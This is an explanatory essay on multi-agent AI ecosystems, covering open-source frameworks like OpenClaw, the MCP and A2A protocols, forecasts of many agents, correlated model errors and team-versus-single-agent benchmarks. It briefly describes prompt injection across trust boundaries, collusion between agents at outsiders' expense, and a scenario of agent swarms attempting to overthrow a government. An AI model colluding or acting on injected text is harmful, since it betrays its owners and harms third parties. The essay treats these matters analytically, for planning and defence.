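# Multi-agent AI ecosystems and the role of open-source agent frameworks

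## What AI agents, agent frameworks and agent ecosystems are

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions towards a goal as well as write text. Without tools, the model can only suggest a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent can do those things itself through the software around the model, called the agent framework, which supplies its tools, memory, permissions and message channels. Programmers also call this software a harness. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses that word for the scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow, and gives OpenClaw, the best-known open-source framework, as an example.

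Every agent has an owner, the person or organisation it acts for. An agent ecosystem is a population of agents with different owners, together with the frameworks, protocols, registries and markets they share. Many people in AI expect these populations to become very large.

For example, Nadia wants to meet Owen for an hour next week. Each of them has an agent that acts as an assistant. The agent's framework runs on its owner's computer, and the agent can read its owner's calendar and mail. Nadia types into a chat app, "Find an hour with Owen next week, any day but Friday."

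### One turn of the loop

OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent loop* divides a turn into intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming (passing on output as it appears) and persistence (saving the record). During intake, the framework receives Nadia's message and works out which conversation it belongs to.

Context assembly matters more, because the model keeps no memory between calls and the framework has to supply everything relevant each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, a note on the working folder and, at the end, the user's new message. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. From highest to lowest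 priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

The framework then sends the whole package to the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw does this through a standard API call to whichever model provider the owner has configured. If that provider is an outside company, Nadia's calendar entries leave her computer even though the framework runs on it.

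The model outputs either a final reply or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here perhaps a calendar search from Monday to Thursday. The framework, not the model, reads the request, checks that the arguments fit the tool's definition, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. It then calls the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats this until the model produces a reply with no tool call.

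Nadia's request might take three passes:

1. The model requests the calendar search.
2. The prompt now includes the result (Tuesday at 14:00 and Wednesday at 10:00 are free), and the model requests a message to Owen's assistant.
3. The framework has added a confirmation that the message went out, and the model writes to Nadia that it has proposed two times.

That ends the turn. Owen's answer, when it comes, starts another.

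On longer jobs, the prompt can outgrow the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and the prompt grows with each. Frameworks therefore compact the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version once it passes a set length. If that version omits Nadia's condition about Friday, the condition is no longer in the prompt. The owner does not have to be present for any of this. OpenClaw's default time limit for a single model attempt is 48 hours.

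*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop of planning, acting and observing to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. It notes that chess engines and self-driving cars have such loops too, but that agents built on language models are general-purpose. When the study says an agent "plans", "chooses" or "negotiates", it means that the agent produces outputs people would associate with those activities if a human had produced them. It does not mean that the agent has human understanding or intent.

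### Model, framework, tool, skill and protocol

An AI agent's parts come from different suppliers and differ in how open they are. Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and share, while an open-weights model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.

| Part | What it is | In Nadia's case | Can it be open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that turns a prompt into a reply or a tool call | Claude, a GPT model or DeepSeek | Some models have open weights; many of the most widely used are closed |
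| Framework | The software that runs the loop | OpenClaw | Yes; OpenClaw and Codex CLI are open source |
| Tool | A function the agent can call | Searching the calendar, sending a message | The connecting code can be; the service behind it often is not |
| Skill | An add-on package of written instructions, often with code | How Nadia likes her meetings arranged | Yes; the format is an open standard |
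| Protocol | A shared standard for connections | MCP to reach the calendar, A2A to reach Owen's assistant | Yes; both are open standards |

The model is the part most likely to be closed, and open-source frameworks often call closed models. Nadia can read every line of OpenClaw and see exactly what it sends to a closed model, but she can't inspect the model itself, which decides what to do next. An open framework does let her choose the model. Bolin writes that Codex CLI works with any endpoint (the network address of a model service) that implements the same interface, and OpenClaw also connects to models from competing companies. With an open-weights model and enough hardware, she could keep the whole loop on her own machines. Open code also lets outsiders look for flaws. They can file a security advisory, a formal report of a suspected vulnerability, which the maintainers publish if they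 accept it and close if they do not.

Tools and skills both extend what an agent can do. OpenClaw's *Overview* describes a tool as a typed function, such as running a command, operating a browser or sending a message. A skill is a set of instructions that the framework loads into the prompt, which is useful when an agent has the tools for a task but lacks the procedure. Nadia might have a skill for meetings that tells her agent to offer two slots, schedule nothing before ten and leave half an hour for travel. The Agent Skills open standard defines a skill as a folder containing a file called SKILL.md, plus optional scripts and reference material. To save space, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at the start, and reads the full text when a task matches. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent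 Skills* (2025), made it an open standard that December. OpenClaw also has plugins, which are code packages that can add tools, message channels or model providers.

The difference matters when an owner wants to restrain an agent. A line in a skill that forbids sending mail is more text for the model, which might not comply. If the owner instead rules out the mail tool in OpenClaw's tool policy, the model never receives the tool's definition, because OpenClaw applies the policy before calling the model.

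Protocols let components from different makers work together. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called an MCP server offers access to, say, a calendar, and any framework that implements the protocol can use it. In the November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), the host application (here Nadia's framework) creates a separate client for each server, which keeps the servers separate from one another. The current version, from July 2026, replaced long-lived sessions with single requests and responses. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's developer kits, but this figure includes automated builds, so it doesn't measure the number of users. The more than 950 MCP servers in Claude's directory are perhaps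 a better sign that software companies have adopted the standard.

A2A, or Agent2Agent, is an open standard for sending messages and delegating tasks between agents. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* explains that a tool performs a discrete function, whereas an exchange between agents can go back and forth and keep its state. For example, a calendar search returns a result, while Owen's assistant might ask a question, wait a day for Owen, or decline.

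*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that identifies the agent, lists its abilities and gives the address and login method other agents need to contact it. A task is the unit of work and moves through states such as "working", "input required", "completed" and "rejected". Messages pass between the agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. Agents remain opaque to each other, so Nadia's assistant can see another agent's card and the progress of a task, but not that agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

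Companies already use A2A between agents with different owners. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, hands long-running tasks to agents inside apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. The foundation, which hosts both protocols, says over 150 organisations support A2A, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it. Two personal assistants like Nadia's and Owen's do not strictly need A2A, since they could exchange ordinary emails.

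### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

A multi-agent system is two or more agents that exchange messages or act on shared resources. The agents may have one owner or several, and these two arrangements have little else in common.

In one of them, a single owner runs a team of agents. An orchestrator divides a task and hands out the parts to subagents. Nadia's assistant could have one subagent search the calendar while another looks up travel times, and then combine the results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes this arrangement formally. A delegating agent chooses how to split the task and assigns each subtask to a sub-agent, which works from its own local context. The delegating agent then merges the outputs into a single result, for instance by a vote. The gap in information already appears here, because the orchestrator sees what its subagents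 return but not everything they saw.

In the other arrangement, agents belonging to many owners meet in shared places. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a coordination protocol, distinguishes the two arrangements by whom the agents answer to, and calls owners "principals". A session is single-principal if every agent answers to the same principal. It is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent present and no principal has authority over another's agents.

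Nadia can settle a disagreement between her own subagents about Tuesday, but no one has authority over both her assistant and Owen's. Her subagents can trust each other's reports, whereas Owen's assistant follows policies that she cannot see and might have reason to overstate how busy Owen is. If the two calendars end up with different times, the record of what happened is split between logs on two people's computers.

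Researchers have tested agents in almost exactly this situation. In *MASBench* (2026), agents that each see only their own list of busy hours negotiate a slot in plain language. They take turns sending messages that all of them can see, and after each round a neutral agent with no access to the calendars reads the log to determine whether they have agreed. Nadia and Owen would have no such referee unless somebody provided one. In *CalBench*, Goodman (2026) had agents schedule a stream of meetings across private calendars while keeping disruption low, and compared their results with the best possible schedules. Across seven model families, agents often completed bookings that caused more disruption than necessary, and the amount they communicated did not predict better results. An agent that kept quiet to protect its owner's privacy could also deprive the others of information they needed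 to share the inconvenience fairly. The problems were solvable and the agents were working towards a common goal, so the difficulty came from private information alone and not from bad faith.

Shared places differ in who sets the rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents operate across public infrastructure with no central authority. Each organisation has less control on its own at each successive tier. Reid and colleagues do not directly analyse dealings between private individuals' agents, such as Nadia's and Owen's, but those two agents plainly belong in the third tier if they communicate over ordinary email.

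Agents with different owners can also collude, which means coordinating in ways that harm outsiders or break the rules the agents should follow. Two assistants can agree on a meeting time without colluding, but if two landlords' agents agreed on rents, they would be colluding at the tenants' expense.

### Where Nadia's control ends

Suppose Owen accepts Tuesday and suggests a restaurant. Nadia's assistant checks her calendar with a tool she controls and settles the time with another agent, which she does not control. To book the table, it calls the restaurant's reservation system. This system is not an agent, but it belongs to someone else and has its own terms and its own record of what she ordered.

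Everything that comes back from these places enters the same prompt as Nadia's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent reads some text and wrongly treats it as instructions. The trust boundary separates the people and data allowed to direct an agent from everything else it encounters. Nadia's messages are inside the boundary, while Owen's emails and the restaurant's web page are outside it, even though the agent has to read them to do its work.

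A sandbox limits the damage when an agent gets this wrong. It is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can read, change or contact. Its protection depends on which tools run inside it. Codex CLI's sandbox, for example, covers only the framework's own command-line tool, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

Anyone who plans for a world of such agents, or wants to run an agent, faces several decisions. The broadest is whether to believe the forecast of a many-agent future. Someone with a specific task has to decide whether it needs several agents or only one, and which framework to run. They also have to limit the agent by deciding whose instructions it follows, what it can access, and how it handles hostile text and add-ons. Groups of agents need their own tests because some failures arise only when agents interact. When the agents have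 different owners, somebody has to decide what rules they need and who can enforce them.

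## Judging the forecast that AI will consist of many agents

On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had hired Peter Steinberger, the developer of OpenClaw. In the same post, Altman wrote that "the future is going to be extremely multi-agent" and that OpenAI considered it important to support open source as part of that (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The post contains no numbers or dates and describes this future only as one in which very smart agents interact to do useful things for people.

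The idea that AI will consist of many agents is much older than OpenClaw. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) took a society of interacting agents as the default scenario for advanced AI. Hutter contrasted a world of free agents with a single individual or a tightly controlled society. This contrast also matters for Altman's forecast, because a very large number of agents under tight control could behave much like one system.

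### Three claims in one forecast

"Extremely multi-agent" can mean at least three things:

- **Many instances:** large numbers of agents run at the same time.
- **Many owners:** the agents act for many different people and organisations.
- **Many independent decision-makers:** the agents' choices vary separately, so a mistake by one says little about what the others will do, and no single party can change them all.

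The evidence that AI will consist of many instances is already strong. These instances are likely to have many owners wherever people's interests conflict. The claim that they will be independent is the most doubtful of the three, and it doesn't follow from the other two.

Suppose 200 owners run five agents each, for 1,000 agents in total, and each owner picks one of three models. Model A powers 600 of the agents, model B 300 and model C 100. A new kind of fraudulent invoice appears, and each agent has a 5% chance of paying it. The table compares two extreme cases. In the first, all 1,000 agents make mistakes independently. In the second, agents that share a model always make the same mistakes, while the three models make mistakes independently of one another.

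| | All agents err independently | Agents with the same model err together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that pay | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that no agent pays | Practically zero | 86% |
| Chance that 600 or more pay | Practically zero | 5% |

Both columns have the same average, but in the second there is a one-in-twenty chance that model A fails and 120 owners who have never dealt with each other lose money at once.

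Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have different prompts, tools and memories. Even a modest correlation removes most of the independence, though. If *n* agents' errors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, then averaging their judgements is only as reliable as averaging the judgements of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent agents. For 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about 9.9. Adding more agents can never raise it above 1/*ρ*, which is 10.

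Agents that run on the same model can still have different goals if they have different owners. For example, one copy may follow a buyer's instructions while another follows a seller's. They would still tend to make the same errors because they share a model.

### Many instances are already here

The number of agents that can run at once depends mostly on the cost of computation. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises an essay on this by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind. Genewein estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year and that training algorithms have become three to six times more efficient each year. Even with the lower efficiency figure, the combined gain is 4.5 times a year, or roughly three million times in a decade. Genewein projects a smaller, millionfold gain, which means an intellectual task that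 needs $1 billion of computation today might need $1,000 in ten years. Not all gains in training carry over to running a finished model, so this projection could be too high. But even Genewein's cautious estimate, which allows for physical and economic limits, is that the number of available agents will grow more than a thousandfold by 2030.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks only for himself here, expects similar numbers and is alarmed by them. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that AI will soon speed up AI research, which could lead to billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. He worries that a swarm of them might then try to overthrow a government. This danger depends on the agents acting together, so he is forecasting many instances with very little independence.

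Some of the biggest agent teams companies have publicly described fit the same pattern. In December 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), a team of agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them.

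Three months earlier, Anthropic reported that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, who said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He also suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

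Anthropic's search had about 950 instances, one owner and one family of models. It shows that many instances can be useful without many owners or independent decision-makers. Dealings between owners could still be common, because laboratories publicise their large projects, while no one announces routine exchanges such as two strangers' assistants booking a meeting.

### Specialists or one general model

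All those instances could be copies of one general assistant. The usual counterargument is that specialised systems will do most of the work. Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before language models were widely used, and expected AI to grow as a collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines an AI service as one that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. An open-ended agent, by contrast, pursues its goals indefinitely.

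Drexler's argument has three main premises. Specialised services can be combined into complex ones, with some services only coordinating the others. Developing a new service is itself a service, so as AI automates more of AI research, the collection of services can extend itself to new tasks without any single agent that rewrites itself. And developers can test a stable product with a fixed purpose more thoroughly than a system that keeps changing. If these premises hold, the collection becomes capable of almost anything, and a general agent that improves itself would add little. Agents would still exist, but as products for particular jobs.

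The premise about automating research looks good so far. Christiano expects AI to start automating AI research, as it has already started to automate mathematics. The premise about specialisation has held up less well. Drexler's 2019 examples of services included translation, image recognition and speech recognition, which mostly came from separate systems then. Today a single general model can often do all three. People also run assistants such as OpenClaw that keep memories and work for months, which makes them quite different from bounded services. However, the jobs that an orchestrator gives its subagents do fit Drexler's description.

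Drexler also gives a reason to expect few developers. A company that pools the experience of all its deployed systems can improve every one of them. For example, a developer of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. This advantage grows with the company's size. So although the services model predicts many separate jobs, a handful of companies could supply the AI models for nearly all of them.

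*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that this ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. The hypothesis relies on four premises: agents have complementary skills, specialists are cheaper than the best general models, knowledge is dispersed among many parties, and the cost of connecting agents is falling.

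The paper illustrates complementary skills with a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to search for news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them with code, and then writes the summary. But the three helpers differ mainly in their tools, so one agent with a search tool, a document parser and a way to run code could do the whole job in a single loop. The premise depends on differences that are harder to remove. The paper gives one example, that a framework tuned to one field can make an agent better there and worse elsewhere. Private data and specially trained models would be others.

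Part of the evidence for this premise is out of date. In December 2025, the first version of the paper put most models' time horizon on software tasks below three hours. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes about half the time. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single agent now needs less help with long jobs. The same progress also makes each agent in a network more capable, so it does not refute the hypothesis. The paper also observes that models solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones. This is still true, but it is a reason to use several agents only if they fail at different things.

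The price premise is harder to judge. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the best general models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if general models become much cheaper. But a business also has to find, test and maintain the specialist. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per task, a specialist costs 2 cents, and choosing and testing the specialist takes $200 of staff time. Over 10,000 tasks, the specialist saves $800, well above the $200. If both prices fall to a tenth, it saves only $80, and the business would need 100,000 tasks to save $800 again. Specialists will therefore do best where the volume of work grows at least as fast as prices fall.

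Tomašev and colleagues treat the standards MCP and A2A as critical to their scenario. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network stays sparse. If standards make it almost effortless, the number of connections could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards. Use of A2A would be stronger evidence for the many-agent hypothesis than use of MCP, because A2A connects agents to each other, while MCP connects an agent to tools, which helps a lone general agent at least as much as a network. They also warn that new technologies often lower measured productivity at first, while firms reorganise around them. Slow adoption over the next year or two would therefore not refute the hypothesis, which makes it difficult to test soon.

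*Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* (iXBT, 2026) reports that the Google DeepMind researchers accept there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence, and that AGI could instead arrive as one model. They still argue for preparing safeguards for whole groups of agents, and this argument requires only that the scenario be plausible. Genewein also treats coordination among many agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside larger models, new technical approaches and AI that improves itself. These routes can combine, and Genewein notes that coordination losses grow as the number of agents rises.

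### Does intelligence need company?

Another argument for many agents starts from human history. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things no member fully understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. If AI develops in the same way, the next leap will come from societies of agents and people.

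Evans and colleagues draw their experimental evidence from inside individual models. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and report that these steps often read like a debate among several voices that question and check one another. After testing the effect of prompting and amplifying this debate, they concluded that it accounts for the models' advantage on hard reasoning tasks. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made the debate more common.

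This is good evidence that several perspectives can improve reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the perspectives have to belong to separate agents, because a single model produced them all. If one model can debate with itself, separate agents have to add something more, such as different information or a tendency to make different errors.

The historical analogy also leaves out a difference between brains and models. People rely on societies partly because no brain can hold everything a society knows and no one can copy one brain's contents into another. Developers can copy a model as often as they like. Evans and colleagues themselves describe language models as trained on the accumulated output of human social life, which could be a reason to expect a single model to contain much of what used to require a society.

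In September 2026 two of the three authors returned to the argument with James Manyika of Google. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. *Agent networks* (Neely, 2026) quotes some of the essay's more specific claims. One is that software which orchestrates several models can often outperform a single model that is nominally smarter. Tests can settle that claim, task by task. Another is that an agent is a changing combination of models, stored information and tools, even though it looks like a single thing. This is a reasonable description of how frameworks operate, but in a forecast it risks making the many-agent future true by definition, because even one assistant working for one person would count as a society.

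Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions, but they do not derive these figures. They cite OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched on 28 January 2026, as early signs of such a world. Moltbook is shaky evidence. *Autoreflection* (2026) recounts that the technology press announced the arrival of AGI, then within days reported that people could operate accounts and pretend to be agents. Zvi judged in *AI #154* (February 2026) that OpenClaw and Moltbook were important but early, since neither security nor reliability was good enough yet. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but the difficulty of telling agents from people on such a site does not depend on how capable the agents are.

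### Many owners

The best argument that AI agents will have many owners is that people and firms want different things, and each wants a representative on its own side. This argument doesn't depend on what produces intelligence. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who studied multi-agent systems, explained in *On agent-based software engineering* (2000) that many problems involve parties with competing interests and separate control over their own affairs, and that software for such problems needs an agent for each party.

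Suppose Nadia wants to buy Owen's car. She would pay up to €9,000, and he would accept as little as €7,000. Any price in between suits them both, but each extra euro for Owen is a euro less for Nadia. An agent acting for both would know both limits and have to decide how to divide the €2,000 difference. Neither has much reason to trust it with that decision. Each is better off with their own agent, which keeps their limit private and follows only their instructions.

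Scheduling a meeting is different, because Nadia and Owen mostly want the same thing. A shared service that could read both calendars would find the best time immediately. Goodman's scheduling experiments showed that the results can be worse when calendars are kept private. When people's interests mostly agree, one common service is the more efficient choice, provided they are willing to hand over their data.

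Many dealings will not need a second agent. Most shops don't negotiate their prices, so Nadia's agent can use their websites as tools, just as it uses the restaurant's reservation system. If everyone has an assistant, there could therefore be billions of agents with different owners that rarely deal directly with one another.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that markets work because each participant acts on its own information and prices then combine the results. This is a good reason to expect separate owners, since Nadia knows things about her needs and finances that no central system does. But it isn't evidence about how many models there will be, because 200 owners, each with private information, can all use the same model.

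Accountability is another reason. Bratton and colleagues claim in their essay that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. Neely agrees about output quality but not about responsibility, because a named person still has to answer for the system. If courts and regulators take the same view, companies will need to be able to identify which agents are theirs, even when they rent the models from someone else.

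### Independence is the weak point

Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that agents may be copies of a single base model, since copies are less likely to pursue conflicting goals. But their hypothesis also requires agents with complementary skills. Copies can specialise to some extent through different tools, instructions and data, but they still share any blind spots from their training. A network that uses copies to improve coordination therefore benefits less from having its members check one another.

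This matters for any scheme in which agents supervise other agents. Drexler lists competition and adversarial checks among the strengths of the services model, and Evans and colleagues describe conflict between agents as a resource. Both depend on the checker noticing what the original agent missed. If Nadia's assistant accepts a forged invoice and a second copy of the same model reviews the payment, it may well accept the invoice for the same reason.

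A shared model also gives its provider a single point of control over many agents. By changing the model, the provider can alter the behaviour of all these agents on the same day, without their owners' consent. If Nadia's and Owen's agents run on the same closed model while they negotiate over the car, one company supplies the judgement on both sides. This is a concern even if the company favours neither of them, because a flaw that makes the model concede too early would distort both sides' bargaining.

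Some factors favor variety instead. Owners of open frameworks such as OpenClaw can switch models, and anyone who runs an open-weights model can refuse updates and modify it. If specialists stay cheaper, firms will also spread their work across more models. Hutter predicted that free agents competing for computing resources would face evolutionary pressure to become more intelligent. That pressure could produce variety or lead everyone to choose whichever model currently performs best. It's hard to say which effect will be stronger.

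### Who is making the forecast

Several of the forecasters have a commercial interest in being right. Altman added in his post, quoted in Deccan Herald, that OpenAI expected this work to quickly become core to its products. A company that charges for the use of its models also earns more when people run more agents. Tomašev and colleagues work at Google DeepMind. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas belong to a Google research team, and Google introduced A2A. Google executives, including Manyika, run the DeepMind Institute, which published the September essay, although its essays express their authors' own views, according to Infobae's *Google lanza el Instituto DeepMind para debatir sobre el futuro* (2026).

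These interests don't all favor the same forecast. OpenAI and Google also sell large general models, and they would profit greatly if one system took over everyone else's work. Drexler and Jennings made their arguments at universities, years before there was much of a market for agents. *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction* (De Domenico, 2026), published in Nature Communications, describes a shift from stand-alone models to interacting agents. This shift is in how developers build systems, and the description would still be accurate if each system had a single owner. An unsupported prediction from a seller such as Altman generally deserves little weight, but anyone can check the premises of the arguments from Google's researchers.

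Altman's promise to support open source is separate from the forecast. Anthropic's 950 agents ran on a closed model, and a world of many agents could run entirely on closed software. Gruber (2026) quipped in reply to the post that OpenClaw would remain as open as the "open" in OpenAI's name, which is a reason to doubt the promise but not the forecast. Open frameworks can make the other two claims more likely to come true, because they let more people run their own agents and choose the models behind them.

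### Observations that would favour each claim

The useful measure for distinguishing the claims is the share of agents' messages that go to agents with a different owner. A raw count of messages between agents would not distinguish them, because it includes messages between agents with the same owner. If Anthropic's 950 agents had sent each other a million messages, the count would include all of them, even though none went to another owner's agents.

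Counting model families has a similar problem, since a family that almost no one uses adds little variety but still counts as one. One solution is to weight the count by usage. The effective number of families is then 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the families' shares of the agents in use. In the example with 1,000 instances, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the squares add up to 0.46 and the effective number is about 2.2. With equal shares, it would be 3.

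| Observation | What it would favour | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The number of agents running at once keeps rising | Many instances | One assistant may call several models, so the count depends on the definition |
| A rising share of agents' messages goes to agents with other owners | Many owners | People can pose as agents, and agents can use ordinary email that no one counts |
| More purchases and contracts have an agent with authority to commit on each side | Many owners | A purchase through a shop's website involves only the buyer's agent |
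| The effective number of model families rises | Independent decision-makers | Different families may have learned from similar data |
| Agents with different owners make different mistakes on the same test | Independent decision-makers | Laboratory tests may leave out the instructions and data that make agents differ in use |

Transactions between agents are better evidence than messages, because someone has paid for the result and can complain if it goes wrong. Overlap in the agents' mistakes is better evidence than the number of model families, because it directly measures how independent the agents are. The number of organisations supporting a protocol such as A2A measures none of these.

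Tomašev and colleagues propose a further test for patchwork AGI itself. Observers would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can solve, and look for groups that routinely solve problems in a wide range of fields that none of their members can solve alone. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data. Tomašev and colleagues admit that almost any network could pass with enough human help. They would still count a network that hires people for narrow jobs, provided that the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating. The test should also compare each group with a single agent that has the same tools and computation, because a group may beat its individual members only by having more of both.

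## Deciding whether a task needs one agent or several

An owner with a particular task can give it to one agent or to a team. One agent is the sensible default. It sees everything that has happened so far, while each member of a team sees only its own part and whatever the others put in their messages. A team also tends to use more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. Six questions, roughly in this order, help to show whether a team is worth it:

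1. Can the task be divided?
2. Do the parts depend on one another?
3. How good is one agent already?
4. How alike are the agents' errors?
5. Who checks the merged result?
6. What does the team cost in tokens?

If a task can't be split into parts, extra agents are mainly useful for attempting the whole task separately and comparing their answers. This helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

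### Can the task be divided?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the most extensive comparison so far. Each of their 260 configurations combined one model, one of six benchmarks and one of five architectures, or ways of organising agents:

- A single agent does all the work in one loop.
- In an independent team, three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
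- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work over as many as five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its subagents can also message one another.

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the most capable was GPT-5. All configurations for a benchmark used the same prompts and tools. Teams and single agents had matched budgets of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt on average, so that a team couldn't score higher simply by reasoning more.

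| Benchmark | Task | One agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Research and analyse companies | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Combine information from many web pages | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised), +1.7% (independent) |
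| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score. The +80.8% for a centralised team on Finance-Agent is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 percentage points. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%, so an owner who knows only that a system has several agents can predict almost nothing about how well it will do.

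The finance tasks divide into parts that don't depend on each other. One agent can read the news about a merger while a second reads company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent ran the same searches one after another and explored none of them in depth.

PlanCraft gives an example of a task that is not worth dividing among agents. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But the lookup is instant and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the third agent had anything to do. The team used much of its budget on messages about a three-step task. Before dividing a task, an owner should check that each part is substantial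 and that an agent can finish it without the other agents' results.

### Do the parts depend on one another?

Some tasks divide easily into parts that then have to fit together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports two experiments that differ in this respect.

In a search for security vulnerabilities, an agent that misses a flaw does no harm to another agent's search. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects, giving them all the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens. Separate agents using the same model, each assigned its own section of code, found 21 vulnerabilities with 6.5 million tokens.

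The team found 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens and the separate agents found 3.2, but they weren't searching the same code. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look in each project's core directories, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the team found were elsewhere. Within the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to look wherever flaws were easiest to find. A third group with the same freedom but no forum would have shown how much the forum contributed.

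The team's members built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which separate agents couldn't do. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so an owner who can afford it might run both. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a team running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

Software work is harder to divide among agents, because one agent's change can break another's. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work.

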